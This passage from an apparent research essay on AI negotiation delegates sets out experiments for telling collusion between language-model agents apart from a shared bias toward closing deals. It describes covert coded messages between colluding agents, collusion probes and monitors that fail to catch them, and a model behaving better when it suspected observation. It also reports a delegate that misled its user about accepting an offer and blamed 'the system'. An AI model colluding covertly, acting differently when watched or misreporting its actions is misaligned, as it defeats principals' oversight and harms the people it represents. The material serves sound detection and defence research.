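| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.73 to 0.91 | | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36 to 0.39 (two training runs) | | 0.24 | 0.08 |

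Every value in the last column is at least double the 0.04 for unrelated delegates. The conversion is rough because some of these correlations are based on the size of an error and others only on whether an answer was right.

A correlation between errors does not show what caused it. In the study of numerical estimates, models erred on the same items and in the same direction. Training on similar text could produce that pattern, but so could oddities in the questions or mistakes in the answer key. An audit of the key suggested that its mistakes were not the main cause.

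### Choosing a different model

A principal might choose a delegate from another developer to avoid shared bias, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Errors were less correlated across model families than within them, clearly in *Hidden Clones* and slightly in *LLMs as a Jury*. In the study of numerical estimates, models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which were more alike than two Qwen models of different sizes.

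Even where switching model families helps, it helps less than reducing the bias itself. If *p* = 0.2 and switching lowers *r* from 0.67 to 0.53, the difference reported in *Hidden Clones*, the chance that both delegates are biased falls from about 0.15 to 0.12. Halving *p* while leaving *r* at 0.67 lowers that chance to 0.07. If one principal's delegate is never biased, the chance is zero, which protects the other principal too.

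Asking several models to vote on a deal has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which.

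A reviewing model may also favour work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A reviewer similar to a biased delegate could be lenient in the same way toward the delegate's report on a deal.

### From quiz errors to negotiations

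None of these correlations comes from a negotiation. In a quiz, every model answers the same question with the same information. In the sale at 80, the buyer's delegate knows about the supplier at 75, the seller's delegate knows about the customer at 85, and their instructions conflict. Their errors of arithmetic or fact would probably be less correlated than on a quiz. A general bias toward closing the deal would not depend on the particular facts, so it could be more correlated.

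The nearest test uses coordination games. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third earned a reward for giving a different one. In the first group, copies of each model were substantially more likely than people to give the same answer. With a reward for matching, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. With a reward for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

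Ballestero and colleagues call similarity that arises without any incentive *primary* monoculture, and similarity that agents adjust in response to incentives *strategic* monoculture. A shared agreement bias would be primary monoculture. Copies agreed 27% of the time when they were trying not to, which also shows that a common tendency can persist against the agents' own interest.

There is little evidence from bargaining itself. In a footnote, Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues, which found no sign that outcomes were more uniform when people bargained through AI than when they bargained directly. Liang and Xu explain that the study used one model and varied who wrote its instructions, and that the results reflected and even amplified differences between the writers. If so, *r* may be lower between delegates with personal instructions than between those with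 standard ones.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series, with GPT-4o-mini the exception. The deal rate does not show whether this came from a shared bias toward agreement or from models understanding each other's offers and so closing more good deals, since either would raise it.

One could in principle estimate *r* from Bergemann and colleagues' tournament by counting the deals on the 200 hopeless listings that left both sides past their limits, then comparing that count with the number expected from each side's own rate of bad deals. The estimate would be very imprecise because there were so few losing deals and most of them were one-sided.

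### Whether a shared bias is tacit collusion

An economist might object that this is tacit collusion, because the delegates reach a harmful result without an agreement, and neither could reach it alone. Some definitions of collusion between algorithms depend only on the result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion", which Fish and colleagues study, as above-competitive prices that algorithms produce without being designed to collude. If this definition referred to bad deals instead of high prices, a shared bias would fit it.

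Germany's petrol market seems to strengthen the objection. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in local duopolies rose after both firms had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The sale at 80 likewise needs both delegates.

Collusion and shared bias both need two parties, but for different reasons. A petrol station that keeps its price high alone loses customers to its neighbour. A biased delegate can't close a deal at 80 alone because a contract needs two signatures. Finding that both parties are necessary therefore does not show whether they colluded or shared a bias.

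Collusion differs from a shared bias in that each party's choice depends on how the other will respond. Each of the two sellers described earlier holds the price at 80 only because a cut would bring retaliation. In their last week of trading, each would cut to 75. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a difference in patience between the sellers also makes tacit collusion harder to sustain.

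The biased delegate's rule has no term for patience or for beliefs about what the other side will do next. The delegate signs because its *b* of 6 exceeds its principal's loss of 5. It would do the same with a seller it will never meet again, or with a web page that shows a fixed price of 80.

The delegate leans toward agreement whether or not its opponent is stubborn, even if it learned to do so from other agents' responses. For example, training against stubborn opponents might have taught it that holding out ends in deadlock. A seller who colludes tacitly, by contrast, would change his price if the threat of retaliation disappeared.

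A delegate can be biased toward agreement and also collude. Suppose its *b* is 3, so it would refuse 80 from a stranger. If it accepts 80 from a delegate that has promised to help it close a second contract, the bias accounts for 3 of the principal's loss of 5, and the promise must account for at least the other 2. This is collusion under the definition adopted earlier, although the bias meant that a smaller promise was enough.

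### Whether the distinction matters to the principal

The buyer in the sale at 80 loses 5 whether his delegate took a bribe or merely leaned toward closing, so the distinction may not matter to him. In Liang and Xu's losing contracts, a delegate might have miscalculated, forgotten to check its limit or ignored its instructions. Liang and Xu treat these as equivalent in practice because each ends in a contract that the principal had told the delegate to reject. They recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, whatever the cause.

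This is good advice when the limit is known. A program that blocks any price above 75 stops a sale at 80, so the buyer doesn't need to find out why the delegate accepted that price.

But the program needs the supplier's quote of 75, and the buyer may depend on his delegate to find suppliers. A delegate that is only biased has no reason to hide the supplier. It may report the quote of 75 and then sign at 80 anyway, which the program would catch. A colluding delegate can leave the quote out, so that the program has nothing to compare with 80. So the check can catch a bias but miss collusion. A missing quote would not prove collusion, because delegates also misreport facts for other reasons, as Pan and colleagues found.

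Bias can also do wider harm than bribery, because a biased delegate can cost the buyer money with any seller, while a bribed one may deal well with every seller except the one that pays it.

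## Experiments that tell collusion from a shared bias

Under the earlier definition, two delegates collude only if at least one of them would have acted differently toward a stranger who made the same offers. A tester can check this by pairing a delegate with such a stranger. In the sale at 80, the tester tells the buyer's delegate about the supplier at 75, has the counterpart offer 80, and counts how often the delegate accepts over many trials. The tester then changes one feature of the negotiation and counts again.

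Changing several features at once would make it unclear which one caused a difference between groups of agents. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) makes this point about programs that look for signs of collusion inside a language model. If two groups of agents differ in several ways, such a program may be detecting any of those differences. A gap between the groups can be attributed to one cause only if they differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result of that cause.

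### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations for a bad deal. The last column covers delegates that miscalculate, bargain badly or never learn what their principals want. Each cell gives the predicted change in how often the delegate accepts 80.

| Change | Paid collusion | Shared goal or regard | Shared bias | Weak bargaining or poor instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
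| A script makes the same offers | Falls | Falls | No change | No change, unless the counterpart had talked the delegate round |
| Bare offers replace free talk | Falls if the promises were in words | Falls if the delegates recognised each other by talking | Little change | Falls if the counterpart had talked the delegate round |
| The counterpart is a different model instead of a copy | No change if the new model also pays | Falls if the regard is for copies | No change | May change with the counterpart's skill |
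| The counterpart stops returning favours | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| The tester adds a stake and raises it | Rises with the stake | No change, unless the stake serves the goal | No change | No change |

Replacing the counterpart with a script is the most useful change, because it distinguishes both kinds of collusion from a bias. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a set of tests for personal agents that bargain for a user, Liu (2026) notes that if a language model plays the other side, the result depends partly on that model. Liu's counterparts instead follow fixed rules, which determine how much more or less they concede when a delegate shares evidence or reveals its limit. Liu also describes TERMS-Bench, where a fixed policy chooses the counterpart's moves and a language model only puts them into words.

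The tester could run one script that sends only prices and another that also says how keen it is to close. The second script helps because a silent one differs from a real counterpart in its conversation as well as in its relationship with the delegate. A delegate that refuses the silent script but gives in to the keen one favors any eager counterpart, which is not collusion.

Limiting the delegates to bare offers, with no free talk, is a less informative test. Acceptance could drop under three of the four explanations, and it may not drop at all if the delegates have learned to signal through prices, for example by offering 80.01 instead of 80.

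Results from pairing different models are also hard to interpret, especially if the tester only counts bad deals. If two copies accept losing prices together more often than independent mistakes would explain, the cause could be collusion or a shared bias. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents. Pairing the delegate with a script avoids this problem because the script makes no mistakes of its own that could coincide with the delegate's.

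The last two changes distinguish a delegate that accepts 80 in return for favours from one that shares the counterpart's goal. To test for favours, the tester could have the counterpart help the delegate over several sales, for example by signing harmless extra contracts that count toward the delegate's score. The counterpart then stops helping but keeps offering 80. A delegate that accepted 80 in return for the help should start refusing once it notices, while one that shares the counterpart's goal has no reason to change. The delegate must remember earlier sales to notice that the help has stopped.

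None of the five changes cleanly separates a shared bias from bad arithmetic. To do that, the tester also needs to offer good deals, such as a price of 70, at which the buyer gains as much as he loses at 80. A delegate that only makes arithmetic mistakes would refuse 70 about as often as it accepts 80. If it accepts 80 in 30% of trials and refuses 70 in only 3%, it is biased toward closing deals. The tester can also compare the delegate with a program that lacks this bias. In the chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues found that their Bayesian program often refused offers, while the language models accepted most of them.

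### Four delegates with invented results

Suppose a tester gives four buyers' delegates the same losing offer of 80 from three kinds of counterpart. All the figures are invented.

| Who offers 80 | Delegate A accepts | Delegate B accepts | Delegate C accepts | Delegate D accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script | 30% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| A peer it has never met | 30% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| A peer that has returned favours | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

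If these delegates normally deal with peers that return favours, all four look the same in ordinary use, with a 30% rate of bad deals, but the script distinguishes them.

Delegate A accepts 80 equally often from everyone, which points to a bias, provided it passes the test with good deals. Delegate B accepts 80 in only 5% of trials from a script or an unfamiliar peer, but in 30% from a peer that has returned favours, which points to collusion in exchange for favours. If the peer stopped returning favours, the rate should fall back toward 5%. Delegate C accepts 80 from any peer, whether or not that peer has done it a favour, which suggests a common goal or a regard for other AI delegates.

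Delegate D accepts 80 from a script in 15% of trials, so a bias alone can explain about half of its bad deals. The other half happen only with a peer that has returned favours. Even in those deals, the favours may not account for the whole loss, because a bias also reduces the favour that a peer needs to offer.

Showing that a delegate does not collude takes more trials than catching one that colludes heavily. With 100 trials for each counterpart, Delegate D's gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the tester could be fairly confident that the gap is real but not of its size. Delegate A's gap of zero has a margin of about 13 points, so favours could still add 10 points to its rate of bad deals. With 1,000 trials for each counterpart, A's margin shrinks to 4 points.

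### Replaying a negotiation from its logs

A principal whose delegate has already signed a bad deal may want to know why, but a new scripted experiment may not reproduce what happened. Rose and colleagues' causal condition depends on rerunning an interaction, which they say they could do in their own simulated committees and plan to do. They also mention a statistical substitute, testing whether earlier messages help predict later harmful actions. This test would prove little in a negotiation, where every acceptance follows an offer.

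Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, found a way to do such reruns from logs. He simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. In some markets, two sellers had private instructions that said their bonus depended on their combined profit and gave them a code. The second seller was to hold its price if the first seller's message began with S and lower it if the message began with L.

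Denamganaï then reworded the first seller's message in the prompts that the second seller had received, keeping the meaning but removing the code. He gave both the original and reworded prompts to the second seller and to an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the private instructions or notes. Only a seller with access to the code should respond differently to the two versions.

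The experiment measures how much each agent's behaviour changes when the message is reworded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second seller holds its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the reworded one, while the outsider holds 50% and 45% of the time. With only two possible actions, the change is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.60 for the second seller and 0.05 for the outsider, a gap of 0.55. Denamganaï also subtracts the difference that random variation would produce, so that an erratic agent does not look like a colluder.

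With the code alone, the gap was 0.59. It was about 0.5 when the first seller also stated its intention openly, whether or not the statement agreed with the code. In the three kinds of market without a code, the gap was between −0.10 and −0.01. An AI monitor that read only the first seller's messages found no collusion in the 50 markets. Another that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten honest markets.

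These results support the method, but only for detecting a code that the experimenter planted in the wording. A code in the choice of what to say would survive the rewording. In one market without a code, two sellers had a joint bonus and sent neutral messages, and the gap was still near zero. A gap of zero is therefore no evidence that a bad deal came from a shared bias.

The buyer in the sale at 80 could use the same approach more broadly. He would replay the moment when his delegate accepted 80 under three conditions:

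- the prompt exactly as logged
- the same prompt with every message deleted except the offers
- the original messages given to a fresh copy of the model, with the buyer's instructions but none of the delegate's memory.

If the delegate accepts much less often when it sees only the offers, something in the messages influenced it. If the fresh copy accepts less often, the cause is what the delegate remembered from earlier dealings. If neither change makes a difference, the likely cause is the model itself or the buyer's instructions. For these tests the buyer needs only his own delegate's logs, which he can get more easily than the seller's.

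He would still have to read the deleted messages. If one contained a lie about the supplier at 75, the delegate may have been fooled, and the result would not show collusion. The replay also covers only one decision, so it cannot show how the rest of the talks would have gone if the delegate had refused.

### What can mislead a tester

Opening a private channel between two delegates, as in *Colosseum*, gives them secrecy and more room to talk. Comparing three groups of delegate pairs would separate the two effects. The first group would have only the ordinary channel, the second an extra channel that the principals can read, and the third an extra channel that they cannot read. If bad deals happened in 10%, 18% and 20% of negotiations respectively (again, invented numbers), the extra room to talk would have added 8 percentage points and secrecy 2.

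Experiments that instruct agents to collude have a different problem. Rose and colleagues train small classifiers, called probes, to recognise colluding agents from a model's internal activations. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random colluder as more suspicious than a random honest agent, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their best detectors score close to 1, but in the experiments used to train them, only the colluders were instructed to collude.

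Mohsin and Rahman added a group of agents that received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along with it. A published probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A version of a second published detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on refusers scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the agents' prompts, so it had mostly learned to recognise the prompt.

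They also let agents with identical prompts choose freely whether to collude. A probe trained on these uninstructed choices scored 0.73, which suggests that the model contains some trace of the decision. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest groups, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts. That is too weak for a principal to rely on, but it is the relevant kind of evidence, because nobody will have instructed a commercial delegate to collude.

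Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule based only on votes scored 0.990 after a committee had voted but detected nothing beforehand. A monitor that reads a signed contract at 80 has the same problem. It can detect a bad deal but not its cause, because colluding and biased delegates sign identical contracts. A monitor for delegates would need to train on biased delegates as innocent examples, or it may only learn to flag bad deals.

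The people who write the instructions also differ. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them, and who wrote the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

This result is a reason for caution in judging a delegate that does badly against everyone, like Delegate A. Its model may lean toward agreement, or its principal may have told it to "get this sorted" without mentioning the supplier at 75. The tester can find out by giving the same instructions to several models and several people's instructions to the same model. If one model makes bad deals whoever wrote its instructions, a bias is more likely. If one person's instructions lead to bad deals with every model, the instructions are to blame. Liang and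 Xu used a common prompt so that they could compare the companies behind the models.

Even with good instructions, a model might treat "please reach a deal" as an order to accept any terms. The buyer would see this as a bias, while the developer would see it as obedience. Repeating the test without the phrase would settle which it was.

Delegates may also behave better when they suspect a test, as Claude Opus 5 did when an offer to collude mentioned an observer. If a script sounds artificial, that suspicion alone could produce Delegate C's pattern of few bad deals against the script and many against every peer. Replaying real logs reduces this risk because the delegate received those prompts in ordinary use.

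### Remedies for collusion

If the tester finds that the cause is paid collusion, the principal's main options are to ban side transfers, change the delegates' partners regularly and reward delegates that report an improper offer.

A written ban on side transfers is unlikely to be enough. Rose and colleagues cite Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that merely stating a prohibition does not stop collusion when agents are under pressure to optimise. An operator can instead remove the rewards a counterpart could offer. A delegate has little to receive from a counterpart if it gets no score for closed deals, cannot sign unrelated contracts and cannot see ratings from its counterparts.

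Changing a delegate's partners makes it harder for the delegate to collect on a promise. In the invented results, Delegate B's rate of bad deals would fall from 30% to 5% if it always met unfamiliar peers. Delegate C would still accept 80 in 30% of trials, because its regard extends to any peer. Idowu and colleagues recommend rotating agents' partners, by analogy with regulators that rotate their staff, and suggest anonymous identities that change over time. Both proposals assume that the agents' relationship sustains the collusion.

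The case for rewarding agents that report collusion is weaker. Such rewards work on human cartels because each member fears that another will confess. The truck manufacturer MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. A delegate that has no use for money lacks this incentive. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent may take part in collusion without any internal state that corresponds to knowing about it, and so have nothing to confess. Agents that do respond to rewards might file false reports to earn them.

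The evidence for penalties comes mainly from simple learning algorithms. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues (2024) trained algorithms to set prices and subtracted a penalty from their reward whenever a price rose above the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The penalty worked because the algorithms were still learning from their rewards. A fine does not change a language model that has finished training, although it may influence the company that runs it.

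To test for a shared goal or regard for peers, the operator has to change the goal, for instance by deleting an instruction to favour the marketplace's own users. It can also hide the counterpart's identity. If Delegate C cannot tell that it is dealing with a peer, it may treat the offer as it would treat one from a script.

### Remedies for bias

A biased delegate needs a limit that it cannot override. The program described earlier enforces such a limit, called a reservation price, by blocking any price above 75. The buyer can build this limit into the payment software.

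A walk-away rule reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose Delegate A faces the same offer of 80 three times and has an independent 30% chance of accepting each time. The chance that it accepts at some point is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A rule that ends the talks as soon as the seller repeats an offer above the limit leaves the delegate one decision at that price, so the chance stays at 30%. The buyer loses out if the seller would have lowered the price on the third attempt.

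Retraining addresses the bias itself, for example by penalising deals past the principal's limit, as Bergemann and colleagues propose. But usually only the developer can do it, and too strong a penalty would teach the model to refuse good deals too. The test with offers at 70 would reveal this. Using a different model on each side helps less than reducing the bias.

Where the instructions are the problem, the principal should fix them first. Pan and colleagues found a gain when a user answered the delegate's questions, and it disappeared when the user had nothing to say. This suggests that asking the buyer about his alternatives could prevent some bad deals. A standard form with a field for the price of his best alternative would also help people who are not good at instructing an agent.

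### When the diagnosis is wrong

Most remedies for paid collusion do nothing to correct a biased delegate. Changing partners leaves Delegate A's rate at 30% and only changes which seller gets the deal. Banning transfers and rewarding reports of collusion have no effect, because there are no transfers or collusion. The buyer may then conclude that he is protected because his monitors have found no collusion.

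Treating collusion as a bias works somewhat better. Once a delegate is retrained to hold out, it takes a larger favour to bribe it. This helps with Delegate D, but a large enough favour could still work. A walk-away rule does little, since colluders can agree in the first round. A price limit stops a crude deal at 80, but colluding delegates can move the loss to a term that the software does not check. They could agree on a price of 75 and drop a warranty worth 5 to the buyer, who would be as badly off as at 80.

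The limit works against both causes if it covers the whole contract's value and the figure of 75 does not come from the delegate, so the buyer or a separate program has to ask other suppliers for quotes directly. *Colosseum* provides some evidence for this kind of check. In its experiments, verifying agents' claims against shared records, instead of trusting what other agents said, significantly reduced collusion. Auditing the private channel also significantly reduced collusion, though it would not help with a bias.

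Using different models on the two sides may reduce both collusion and a shared bias toward agreement. Idowu and colleagues report a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which AI agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms. So if bad deals become less common after a change of model, the principal still can't tell which problem he had.

Requiring the buyer's approval could catch both kinds of bad deal, but only if he sees the actual terms. In one of Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the user had left every decision to the delegate. The delegate told him it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for finalising it. The payment software should therefore show the buyer the contract and the competing quotes directly, instead of relying on the delegate's summary.
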